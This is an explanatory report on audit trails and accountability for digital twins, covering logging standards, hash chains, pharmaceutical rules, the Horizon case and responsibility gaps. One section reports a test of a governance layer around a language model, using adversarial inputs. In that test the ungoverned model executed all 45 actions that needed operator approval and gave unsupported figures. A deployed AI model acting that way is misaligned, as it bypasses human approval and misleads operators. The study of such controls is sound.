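In a replay, an investigator runs the recorded inputs through the recorded model and checks whether it produces the same output. A match is good evidence that the record is complete and that the twin produced the recommendation. It doesn't show that the recommendation was right, because a faulty model would produce the same wrong output again.

Changed data are the simplest reason a replay doesn't match the original result. Late readings arrive, staff correct errors, and a weather service replaces yesterday's forecast with today's. If the record contains only a link to "the current forecast", the replay will use the wrong one. Saving a copy of each input, or a permanent reference to a fixed version, solves this.

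Parallel computation causes subtler differences. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A computer that splits a large sum among many processors may add the parts in a different order each time. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but it can change a twin's recommendation when a value is very close to a threshold. If the rule is "stop the pump when the forecast pressure is at least 24 psi", then forecasts of 24.0000000000001 and 23.9999999999999 psi lead to opposite recommendations. Engineers can force a fixed order of calculation, but this usually slows the computation. Otherwise, they need to specify in advance how close a replay must be to the original to count as a match.

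Language models are harder to replay. They usually choose each word partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, a server that processes many users' requests together may do its arithmetic in a different order depending on how busy it is. This can change a word early in an answer, which can change the rest. The supplier may also update the model without changing its name, or retire it.

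The company should save the language model's full instructions, its answer and every tool call it made. Where conventional solvers do the calculations, as in the design of Mylonas and colleagues, an investigator could rerun only the solvers, using the saved tool calls. This would check the numbers but would not explain why the model chose those tools.

### The draft European logging standard

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. European standards bodies are writing prEN 18229-1, the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, to help suppliers comply. They circulated a draft in May 2026. It would apply across sectors, including to digital twins that count as AI systems, though it doesn't mention twins.

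It defines traceability broadly as the ability to trace an AI system and its history, from specification to retirement. A note gives a narrower meaning for the AI Act's logging rule. An authority or the supplier must be able to reconstruct how the system was functioning from its automatically generated logs, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This tests the product, so a twin could pass even if the record contains nothing about why the operator approved the recommendation, which no system generates automatically.

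An event, in the draft, is a change of state or circumstances. It gives four kinds of example:

- changes in inputs, such as sensor values, switches and alarms from connected devices
- changes in the system's performance, its use of computing resources or the accuracy of its predictions
- changes in security status
- changes in data storage, data quality and data integrity

The frozen sensor could count as an event even though its value did not change, because a note to the definition includes expected changes that do not occur. A simple reading of the list would miss this. A supplier that follows the note would have to work out how much each sensor normally varies and log when one stops varying. The draft also requires suppliers to keep reassessing which events to log.

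Under the draft, the supplier has to choose a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose, then examine the hazardous situations it has identified. Certain characteristics of these situations trigger additional requirements. The first question is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the logs must be kept long enough to identify the harm and attribute it.

That rule could matter for a water company. When pressure drops, dirty groundwater can seep into a leaking pipe, and people may fall ill days after the pump is running again. However, the draft counts property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure as harm only when it can injure people, damage their health or interfere with their fundamental rights. A hospital losing its water would probably count, but a laundry losing business would not.

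CEN's members began voting on the draft on 28 May 2026, and ISS (2026), the Serbian standards institute, lists the ballot as lasting 12 weeks. No result has appeared, and CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. The final text may not be much better than the draft, because AI Act standards that get a positive result at this stage can skip the final vote, and the committee will deal with reviewers' comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The EU has so far legally recognised one standard under the Act, in October 2026, which covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

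### What ISO/IEC 24970 asks for

The European draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. In the version that national bodies voted on in the winter of 2025–26 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), a log can include input data, outputs, decisions, error messages, snapshots of the system's state, surrounding conditions and manually added notes. A typical entry has a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the data and a severity level. The suggested event types include "user override".

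*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists what logs must contain under that draft. For each error, logs must record the code, message, severity, impact and context, as well as the operation that failed, any retries and fallbacks, whether the system notified the user, and how it escalated the problem and recovered. Logs must also contain timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

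These fields would have helped in Ohio, where the control room did not know that its alarm software had failed. They would do less for the pump decision, because the twin detected no error. The draft separately requires logging inputs and outputs that are relevant to detecting events, as often as is technically feasible and useful for managing the risk. Whether that includes the raw readings of sensor 17 depends on the supplier's own risk assessment.

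Other parts of the draft correspond closely to past failures. Ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger a log entry. Automated monitoring covers inputs outside the conditions the model was built for, and model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as its surroundings change. The supplier has to explain how accurate the log's timestamps are and what happens when its memory fills up. Another clause covers monitoring the logging component itself for anomalies, a kind of monitoring that FirstEnergy's alarm software lacked in 2003.

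The draft standard leaves much to judgement. Logging must make links between events traceable only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is fair, but it means that two suppliers could follow the standard and keep very different records.

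*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. A catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still labels it a final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German version as a project in progress. A water company buying a digital twin today can write either draft into the contract, but it should name the exact version because the details may change.

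Some sectors have their own drafts. ISO's *Health informatics* (2026) covers audit trails for electronic health records, and a draft from the IEC (2025) covers security events in power systems. They should help show who opened a patient's file or broke into a substation's network. Neither subject includes the forecast that a doctor or grid operator acted on.

### How much storage a full record needs

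Suppose the water company's twin has 100,000 state variables, such as the pressure at each junction and the flow in each pipe, and runs every five minutes. At 8 bytes per number, one full snapshot takes 0.8 megabytes. The 288 daily runs produce 230 megabytes a day, or 84 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a laptop.

Saving one full snapshot a day, and only the changed values for every other run, takes less storage. Each changed value needs about 12 bytes, 8 for the number and 4 to identify its variable. If 5% of the values change noticeably between runs, the changes for each of those runs take 60 kilobytes, and the daily total falls to 18 megabytes.

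Forecasts are much larger. If each run simulates the next 24 hours in five-minute steps for each of 100 demand patterns, it produces 28,800 snapshots, or 23 gigabytes.

| What the company keeps | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot of every run | 230 MB | 84 GB |
| Daily snapshot plus changes | 18 MB | 6.6 GB |
| Every full forecast | 6.6 TB | 2.4 PB |
| Full forecasts for ten decisions a day | 230 GB | 84 TB |

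Saving only the changes cuts storage by a factor of about 13 but makes the record more fragile. To recover the state at 23:55, an investigator has to start from the midnight snapshot and apply 287 sets of changes in order. If one set is missing or damaged, the reconstruction may be wrong from that point until the next snapshot. Hourly snapshots would raise the total to 35 megabytes a day and leave at most 11 sets to apply. Because the software discards changes too small to count as noticeable, the recovered state is also approximate, and a replay from it may not match exactly. For a network of this size, the saving hardly seems worth the trouble, since full snapshots of the twin's state take up little enough storage that the company can keep them.

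The forecasts need a different approach. A reasonable compromise is to keep every full forecast for a week, which takes about 46 terabytes, and to preserve those from around any incident for longer. For all other runs, the company would keep the inputs, the seed and the summary that the operator saw. If it saved only the inputs, model version and random seed for every run, the evidence would depend on a successful replay. Saving full forecasts only when an operator approves something would miss the cases where the operator should have acted and didn't, as in Ohio. A week would still be too short for harm that comes to light slowly, and the law may set its own minimum periods.

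Logging takes up storage, and the ISO/IEC draft warns that it also adds complexity and can slow the AI system down. The delay hardly matters for a twin that runs every five minutes, but it might for one that adjusts equipment many times a second.

### Privacy, trade secrets and watching the operator

A complete record can harm the people in it. Frequent readings from household water meters show when a family gets up and when it goes on holiday, and a twin of a patient's heart contains medical data. A company can reduce the risk by recording demand for a whole street when the twin doesn't need finer detail, or by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Hospitals have fewer options, because a doctor's decision about one patient can't be reconstructed from an average. The ISO/IEC draft allows privacy limits on what a log contains, but requires the supplier to explain and justify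 them.

A supplier may be willing to record that model 4.2 made the recommendation but refuse to hand over the model itself, to protect its main product. The water company could require the supplier to deposit each version with a neutral third party, or to run replays in front of an independent auditor. Either arrangement needs to be in the contract before anything goes wrong. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee to store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. Those conditions are sensible, but a supplier that controls the permissions could use them to delay an investigation.

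A record showing that an operator took 40 seconds to approve a decision is valuable after an outage, but a manager can also use it to rank the night staff by speed. Operators who know this may approve faster, or avoid writing down a doubt that someone could later hold against them, which would make the record weaker evidence.

Guidance from the EDÖB, Switzerland's data protection authority, on logging how organisations process personal data offers a useful precedent. Each log must identify the person who acted, and the organisation must keep it separate from the system it describes. Only people who check compliance or protect and restore the security of the data may access the log, and only for those purposes. A water company could adopt a similar rule for its decision records, allowing their use in investigations, audits and safety reviews but not in routine performance ratings. Keeping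 the records on a separate system would also make it less likely that one crash destroys both them and the twin.

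## How can an audit trail be protected and tested?

A company can protect an audit trail by linking its records with cryptographic hashes, so that any later change causes a mismatch, and by giving the latest hash to someone outside the company. To test the trail, it can alter a copy to check that the change is detected, compare the records with the commands its equipment received, and ask outsiders to reconstruct a decision. It needs these tests because hashes don't show whether a record was accurate when it was made.

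Storing decision records on a separate system guards against a crash, but an administrator of that system can still edit them. Many companies rely on software that only adds rows to its audit table. Buta points out in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, an opinion post for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, that anyone with an administrator's password can bypass this software and change or delete a row directly. Nothing in the system would reveal the change.

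### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose that after the pump outage, someone at the supplier changes "uncertain" to "good" in the second of these records to hide that the twin had received a warning about sensor 17. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

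| | Original record | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:05:00, run complete, no action | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:10:00, sensor 17: 45 psi, status "uncertain" | a94b | 5f70 |
| 3 | 02:10:40, night operator approves stopping pump 3 | 03d8 | e216 |

A checking program that recalculates the chain from the start finds the first mismatch at record 2. If the forger also replaces the stored hash a94b with 5f70, the mismatch moves to record 3, whose stored hash depends on a94b. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from record 2 to the end.

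Someone who controls the whole table can easily alter a record and recalculate the hashes that follow it. An ordinary computer can recalculate a million hashes in about a second, and the forged chain then passes every check. Deleting the last few records is even easier, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. Buta's claim that a company can use a hash chain to "mathematically prove no modification has occurred" therefore holds only if the company can show that the latest hash is the original one.

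Buta also describes some practical problems. If two servers add a record at the same moment, both may build on the same previous hash and break the chain, so the software must add records one at a time. It must also write each record in exactly one format, because "24 psi" and "24.0 psi" have different hashes. A company that adds a chain to an old audit trail should say when the chain begins, because calculating hashes for the older rows would not show what happened to them before that date.

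A chain can hold hashes of records instead of the records themselves. The water company's full forecasts are too large to keep for more than a week or so, but it can put a forecast's hash in the chain and delete the forecast later without breaking the chain.

### Signatures and outside anchors

The company can sign the latest hash with a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. If the private key is stored on the same server as the records, an administrator can sign a forged chain, so Buta suggests signing daily with a key kept offline. A signature still doesn't prove when it was made, because the key holder could sign a forged chain today and give it an earlier date.

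Anchoring solves this by placing the hash beyond the company's control. For instance, a timestamp authority receives the hash, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the records. The company could also send each hash to its regulator.

Anything written since the last anchor can still be forged. If the water company anchors its chain once a day at midnight, someone who learns of the outage at 02:16 has almost 22 hours to rewrite the night's records. Anchoring after every run of the twin would cut that to five minutes, and the 288 daily hashes would take up about 9 kilobytes.

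### Merkle trees

To check one record in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor needs every later record as well. That is slow, and it exposes records that may contain household data or trade secrets. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until a single hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d:

root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )

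To check the third record, an auditor who has the root calculates c from that record. The company supplies d and H(a || b), and the auditor uses all three to calculate the root and compare it with the one they already have. The company has to supply two hashes when there are four records, and one more each time the number of records doubles. For a million records, or about 2²⁰, about 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough to prove that a record belongs to the set.

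A Merkle proof reveals only hashes of the other records, but an outsider might guess a very short record, such as "approved", and confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a random number to each record before hashing prevents this. The proof shows only that a record is in the set, so a company could produce a valid approval from 02:10 without disclosing that the operator had rejected the same recommendation at 02:09.

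### What hashes cannot detect

In the pump example, the value 45 psi was false before it reached the database, so a hash chain would preserve a false value. Sensors can sign their readings, which proves that a reading came from sensor 17, but a sensor frozen at 45 psi would still sign that false value.

Hashes also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If a technician stops the pump from a panel on its casing, and the panel doesn't report to the twin, the chain has no gap. If FirstEnergy's alarm software had been writing to a hash chain when it stalled in 2003, it would have stopped adding records, and every existing record would still have passed the check. A regular "still running" entry would help detect a stall like this, because a missing entry is visible.

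### Blockchains

Some engineers propose keeping a twin's records on a blockchain. This is a hash chain that several organisations hold copies of, with a rule for agreeing on what to add next. Its advantage over an ordinary chain is that no single organisation can rewrite it unnoticed, but this is lost if the supplier runs all the computers that hold the copies.

A blockchain is no better than an ordinary chain at catching a frozen sensor or an unlogged command. It also multiplies storage. Keeping ten copies would take 2.3 gigabytes a day for the water company's full snapshots and 66 terabytes a day for its forecasts. A sensible design would therefore put only hashes on the blockchain and keep the records elsewhere, so the blockchain would just be a more complicated form of anchoring. If the company then lost a record, the hash would prove that something had existed but couldn't be used to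 restore it.

The case for a blockchain is strongest when several organisations contribute to a trail and none trusts another to keep it. The engineers at Wivenhoe worked for three bodies whose interests diverged once the lawsuits began. But three organisations can also exchange signed hashes every few minutes, which gives each of them evidence against the others. This is far simpler than a blockchain and seems the better choice for most twins.

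### Six tests and their measures

A water company could test its audit trail like this:

| Property | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare commands received by equipment with decision records | Commands matched ÷ commands received |
| Reproducibility | Replay a random sample of decisions | Replays within tolerance ÷ replays attempted |
| Tamper evidence | Alter and delete entries in a copy | Changes detected ÷ changes made, and time to detection |
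| Resistance to faults | Shift a clock and cut a network link | Test events recorded once and in order ÷ events sent |
| Attribution | Trace actions to a named person with authority | Actions traced ÷ actions sampled |
| Ease of reconstruction | Give outsiders one decision and a time limit | Questions answered correctly, and time taken |

The completeness test needs a list of commands that doesn't come from the twin, such as one read from the pump controllers' memory. Otherwise the company is comparing the trail with itself. Suppose the testers take 400 commands from the controllers and find that 394 of them, or 98.5%, have a record in the trail of the same pump and action within two seconds. If the 400 were a random sample of the year's 20,000 commands, the 95% confidence interval is about 96.8% to 99.4%, which corresponds to roughly 110 to 650 commands without a record.

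The company can learn more from the six unmatched commands than from the percentage. If they are scattered at random, the network may be losing messages. If all six came from a maintenance laptop plugged straight into a pump, someone can control the company's pumps without the trail recording it. The testers should also look for records of commands that no controller received, since these may reveal equipment that failed to respond.

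The company should choose decisions for the replay test at random, then deliberately add some overrides and high-risk actions. If the true match rate were 95%, 59 replays would all match slightly less than 5% of the time. So 59 matches out of 59 are fairly good evidence that the rate is above 95%, but ten out of ten are not.

In the tampering test, one person secretly changes a copy of the trail, and the staff who run the checking program try to find the changes. These should include deleting the newest record, and altering a record and recalculating every hash that depends on it, because only an outside anchor exposes those two. Detection time depends largely on how often the program runs. If it runs every night, a change made just after a run may go undetected for a day.

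Testers should run fault tests on a duplicate system, not the one that supplies the city. They might set one server's clock back by 90 seconds and disconnect the record store for ten minutes while they send 200 numbered events. After they reconnect it, the store should contain all 200 events, once each, in the right order and with their original times.

To test attribution, testers must trace an action to a named person who had authority for it on that date, so they also need the staff rotas and permission lists from that date. An action under a shared login fails the test, as does an approval by somebody whose authorisation had expired.

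The reconstruction test comes closest to a real investigation. The company could give two engineers from another utility the records of one decision and ask them to answer ten questions in four hours, such as which inputs were out of date and what the operator saw. If a similar exercise had taken place at Wivenhoe before the flood, the outside engineers would probably have asked which strategy was in force and found no answer in the log.

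The six need different pass marks. The checking program should find every change on the list, because the testers know what they altered. An unmatched command to a major pump should be investigated even if 99.9% of all commands are matched.

### A grid twin checked against its audit trail

Mylonas and colleagues used an audit trail as the basis for a large test in their September 2026 study of the Greek grid twin. The governance layer, the software that checks the language model's choice of tools, enforces four rules:

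- only tools on an approved list may run
- no request may exceed its limit of steps, normally five
- no action with side effects may run without the operator's approval
- every number given as a result must come from the solvers' output or the checked details of the request

The test had 118 tasks. Most were ordinary requests for data or simulations, while others involved missing data, failed services, malformed requests or actions that needed approval. Fourteen used adversarial inputs, designed to make the system misbehave. The researchers ran all the tasks five times with their main model (590 runs), then three times with each of four models (1,416 runs). After every run, a test program used the audit trail to reconstruct which tools had run and checked the four rules, without relying on the model's account of its actions.

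The rules held in every run with the layer in place, but not when the researchers removed it and gave the main model the same tasks three times each, for a total of 354 runs. The model carried out all 45 actions that required approval, gave mostly unsupported numbers, and exceeded the step limit in eight runs. The researchers also switched off single protections. Without the check on the form of requests, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through. Without the step limit, 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps, and one made 14 calls. These failures show that the test could detect violations, which makes the clean results more convincing.

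The layer is cheap, too. It added 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request, while the language model took nearly two seconds.

However, the system under test produced both the audit trail and the list of calls that the program compared it with. Mylonas and colleagues treat the layer as trusted. If a fault had made the layer run a tool and omit the call from both records, this comparison would not have detected it, but an independent count of the calls received by the solvers could have. The researchers also did not test whether somebody could alter the trail afterwards.

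A run could also obey all four rules and still give the wrong answer. In 11 of 310 runs on routine tasks, the main model chose the wrong source, date, hour or number of items. In one task, it answered a question about wind power with a figure for solar power. The figure was genuine, and both the answer and the audit trail identified its source, so an attentive operator could have noticed the error. The researchers plan to study whether operators notice such errors.

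### What 1,416 clean runs can prove

A perfect score in a test doesn't prove a perfect system. If a system obeys a rule with probability p, then n independent runs will all be clean with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lower bound that Mylonas and colleagues report:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,416 runs the result is 99.79%, rounded to 99.8%. Even if this figure is right, it allows about one violation in 500 requests. A control room that makes 100 requests a day could have one every five days.

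The calculation wrongly assumes that the runs are independent. Each task appears 12 times, three times for each of four models. The researchers set the models to choose their most likely output every time, so a model tends to behave the same way when it repeats a task. Similarly, weighing 118 people 12 times each gives 1,416 measurements but little more information about a town's average weight than weighing each person once.

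Statisticians can allow for this with an effective number of trials, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Nobody can estimate ρ from this study because no run broke a rule, but trying different values shows how much it matters:

| Assumption | Effective trials | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| All runs independent (ρ = 0) | 1,416 | 99.8% |
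| Runs of a task partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 218 | 98.6% |
| Runs of a task identical (ρ = 1) | 118 | 97.5% |
| Identical runs, only tasks that required approval | 15 | 81.9% |

The last row covers the rule that matters most for human control, but only 15 of the 118 tasks required approval, so most runs provide little evidence about whether the approval gate works. The tasks also resemble one another because the researchers generated them from templates, and only 87 have distinct wording. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that repetitions of related tasks are not independent samples of live operation, and that their bounds describe this set of tasks under the tested conditions.

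The layer is probably more reliable than these figures indicate. It is conventional software that applies the same checks whichever model it supervises, and its code is public, so engineers can inspect the approval gate directly. As a next step, the researchers suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code obeys the rules. Such a proof would be more useful than running the same tasks another thousand times.

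### Audit trails in pharmaceutical manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have had to keep audit trails for decades. A falsified laboratory result can put a dangerous batch on the market, so inspectors examine the history of a record as well as its final value.

In the United States, the main rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1997. *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operators' entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure a record's earlier contents. Companies must also validate their systems, which includes showing that the systems can "discern invalid or altered records". Buta concedes that the rule doesn't explicitly require a hash chain, but argues that a company without one has no good answer when an inspector asks how it would detect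 an altered row.

The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), compares reviewing these trails to assessing crossed-out entries on paper. It says that the people who review a production record should review its audit trail each time. For some records, that means after each significant manufacturing step, and for others, before the company releases the batch. The guidance also says that system administrators should be independent of the people responsible for the records' content. That reduces the risk Buta describes, though an independent administrator can still alter a row.

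The FDA also prohibits "testing into compliance", which means testing samples until one gives the desired result. Aborted runs have to stay in the audit trail. Digital twins need the same rule, because an operator or manager could rerun a forecast with different assumptions until the twin recommends what they already wanted to do. If the decision record includes only the last run, the recommendation looks like independent support for their choice.

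The EU's equivalent, *Annex 11* (2011) of the European Commission's guide to good manufacturing practice, has weaker wording. Under it, companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, whether to build in an audit trail. They should document the reason for any change or deletion of relevant data and review the trail regularly.

A July 2025 draft revision from the international inspection scheme PIC/S is much firmer. Under the draft, systems in which users can change data or settings should automatically log every manual interaction, including who changed what, when and why, with the old and new values. No user should be able to edit the trail, and switching it off should create an entry. Somebody not directly involved in the work should review the trail, normally before the company releases the batch. Since reading every entry may not be effective, reviewers should concentrate on the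 riskiest changes and check the reasons for them. The draft also lists audit trails among the functions that deserve the most attention in validation testing.

The draft mentions hashes only for linking a handwritten signature to an electronic record, and checksums for moving data between locations or into an archive. Buta believes regulators increasingly expect outside anchoring for high-risk records, but neither the 2011 annex nor the draft requires it.

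The group drafting the revision had about 2,900 comments to work through, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead*. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) says the agency's inspectors aim to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. They are working on it in parallel with a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, which was still a draft on 17 November, as the title of Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) indicates. The 2011 version applies until the Commission adopts the revision.

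A water company could adopt most of this, especially the independent reviewer, but two things don't carry over easily. First, the draft's audit-trail section concentrates on what people do to data, so a trail that followed it would record the operator's approval at 02:10 but not necessarily the twin's calculation. Second, a drug company can hold a batch until somebody has reviewed the trail, whereas the pump stops four seconds after the approval. Review can therefore rarely prevent a decision based on a twin, and its main use is to find bad habits and broken records before the next decision.

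### The Post Office Horizon case

Audit trails can end up in court, and the Post Office cases in England show the danger of judges assuming that a computer's records are right. The Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Horizon was not a digital twin, but its records were used to assign responsibility, as a twin's would be after an accident.

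In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A hash chain anchored outside the company could have exposed changes to existing entries, but not wrong sums recorded by a bug or false transactions that Fujitsu's staff added as new entries. If a court had learned only that the chain was intact, it might have trusted the false figures more.

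The law on computer evidence made matters worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made such evidence inadmissible unless it met certain conditions. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the section repealed. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

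A subpostmaster could hardly show otherwise, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. An operator on trial over the pump outage would face the same problem if the water company and its supplier controlled the audit trail.

Another problem with the presumption is that a record can be probably false even when the system that produced it usually works. In an invented example, accounting software handles 50 million transactions a year and creates a false shortfall in one out of every 500,000. It is right 99.9998% of the time but still produces 100 false shortfalls. If dishonest staff cause another 50, the software accounts for two thirds of all shortfalls. Prosecutors see only the shortfalls, so the software's overall accuracy is of little help to a court in judging a particular case. More useful evidence would include known faults in that version of the software, a list of who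 could alter the records, and a comparison with independent evidence such as cash deliveries or, for a pump, the controller's own memory.

Parliament quashed the convictions with an Act that became law on 24 May 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government was considering whether to treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence specifically generated by software. The government also argued that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption could not stop a party from misleading a court. Both points are fair, but withholding the error logs would be much harder if prosecutors had to show that the software was reliable before they could use its records.

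Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and cites a bug in the courts' own software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost. The presumption of reliability was still in force on 10 March 2026, when members of the House of Lords criticised it in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). One called it an "absurdity" that the law treats computer evidence as reliable "even though we know that it often is not".

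## How is responsibility divided between people, organisations and automated systems?

Several people usually share responsibility for a decision based on a digital twin: the operator who approves it, the managers who chose the twin and arranged the operator's work, and the people who provide the twin's data, model and software. The twin contributes to the decision but can't currently be held accountable for it. Each person's responsibility should depend on what they knew, what they had the authority to do, and whether they had the time and means to do it. In practice, much of the blame tends to fall on whoever was operating the system at the time.

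### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to assign responsibility for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In the pump example, somebody chose sensor 17, somebody else wrote code that accepted its stale readings, a designer left the warning off the screen, and the operator approved the recommendation. Each can truthfully say that the outage would not have happened without the others.

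Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts penalties for organisations but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because its members would then be either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did.

He suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "the outage", but a particular manager at the supplier may be responsible for releasing software that used a reading marked "uncertain" without telling the operator. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. The water company's managers could not have known that sensor 17 would freeze at 01:50, but sensors freeze often enough that a competent manager would plan for it.

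Even so, the harm may be out of proportion to anything a single person did. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint named overseers to watch for defects in how the organisation works and either fix them or recommend changes. If the same failure happens again, everyone knows whom to ask. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having many people involved. He also criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately blaming no individuals. It reported that "information was not shared", so reformers could not tell whose job to redesign.

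When many people contribute to a failure, individuals can still be responsible for it. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was also flawed. Several people were responsible, and the hard part was working out who was responsible for what. A good audit trail helps with this, but only if someone was responsible in the first place.

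### Can a learning system leave nobody responsible?

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a gap in responsibility can arise. He says an operating manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing how the machine will behave. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody told the lift to do it. It isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Society can either give up such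 machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which they cause harm for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

The pump outage is not a case of this kind, because accepting a 20-minute-old reading is an ordinary design fault that the supplier could have found with a simple test. A twin that had learned over three mild winters to ignore low pressure in one district would be closer to one.

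Lauwaert and Oimann reply that people can be responsible for events they no longer control. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He cannot control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk and chose to drive. In their view, someone who deploys an autonomous system is in the same position. In a related argument, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) claims that a military commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person had enough control, because the commander could have left the weapon switched off.

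How convincing this argument is depends on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. If a vague sense that something might go wrong is enough, anyone who uses a machine is responsible for everything it does. If they must foresee the exact failure, hardly anyone is ever responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that foreseeing the kind of accident is enough. A commander can foresee civilian deaths, and a water company can foresee low pressure, even if neither can say when or where. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap remains when the consequences are unforeseeable.

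The reply also implies that whoever decided to use the system is responsible. At the water company, that was a senior manager. The twin was already running when the night operator started the job, and she could only choose whether to approve this recommendation.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that too many people are responsible, the reverse of Matthias's worry. He means "strict moral answerability", which a person has if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he would be callous to shrug it off, and the parents are entitled to ask him what happened. On this view the supplier, the maintenance staff and the operator all owe the people in the district an explanation. That seems right, and explaining is a small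 burden for an innocent person. But it leaves open who should explain first, and what to do when each of them points to the next. Kiener himself thinks the real difficulty is coping with so many answerable people.

Most of this debate concerns blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of drone swarms and other crisis-management technology, lists blame as one of four possible gaps in responsibility. The other three occur when the people involved can't explain a decision to others, when public bodies give citizens no explanation, and when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The last gap is the most urgent for a water company, because it exists before an outage and the company can close it by giving someone the job of preventing one.

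Some philosophers would leave certain responsibility gaps open. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that these gaps are sometimes welcome because people face choices with no good answer, and handing such a choice to a machine can spare them from making it. Choosing which of two districts loses its water supply in a drought might be an example, but an error caused by a frozen sensor involves no such choice.

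### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Like a digital twin, the car's self-driving software built a picture of its surroundings from sensor data and relied on a person to catch its mistakes.

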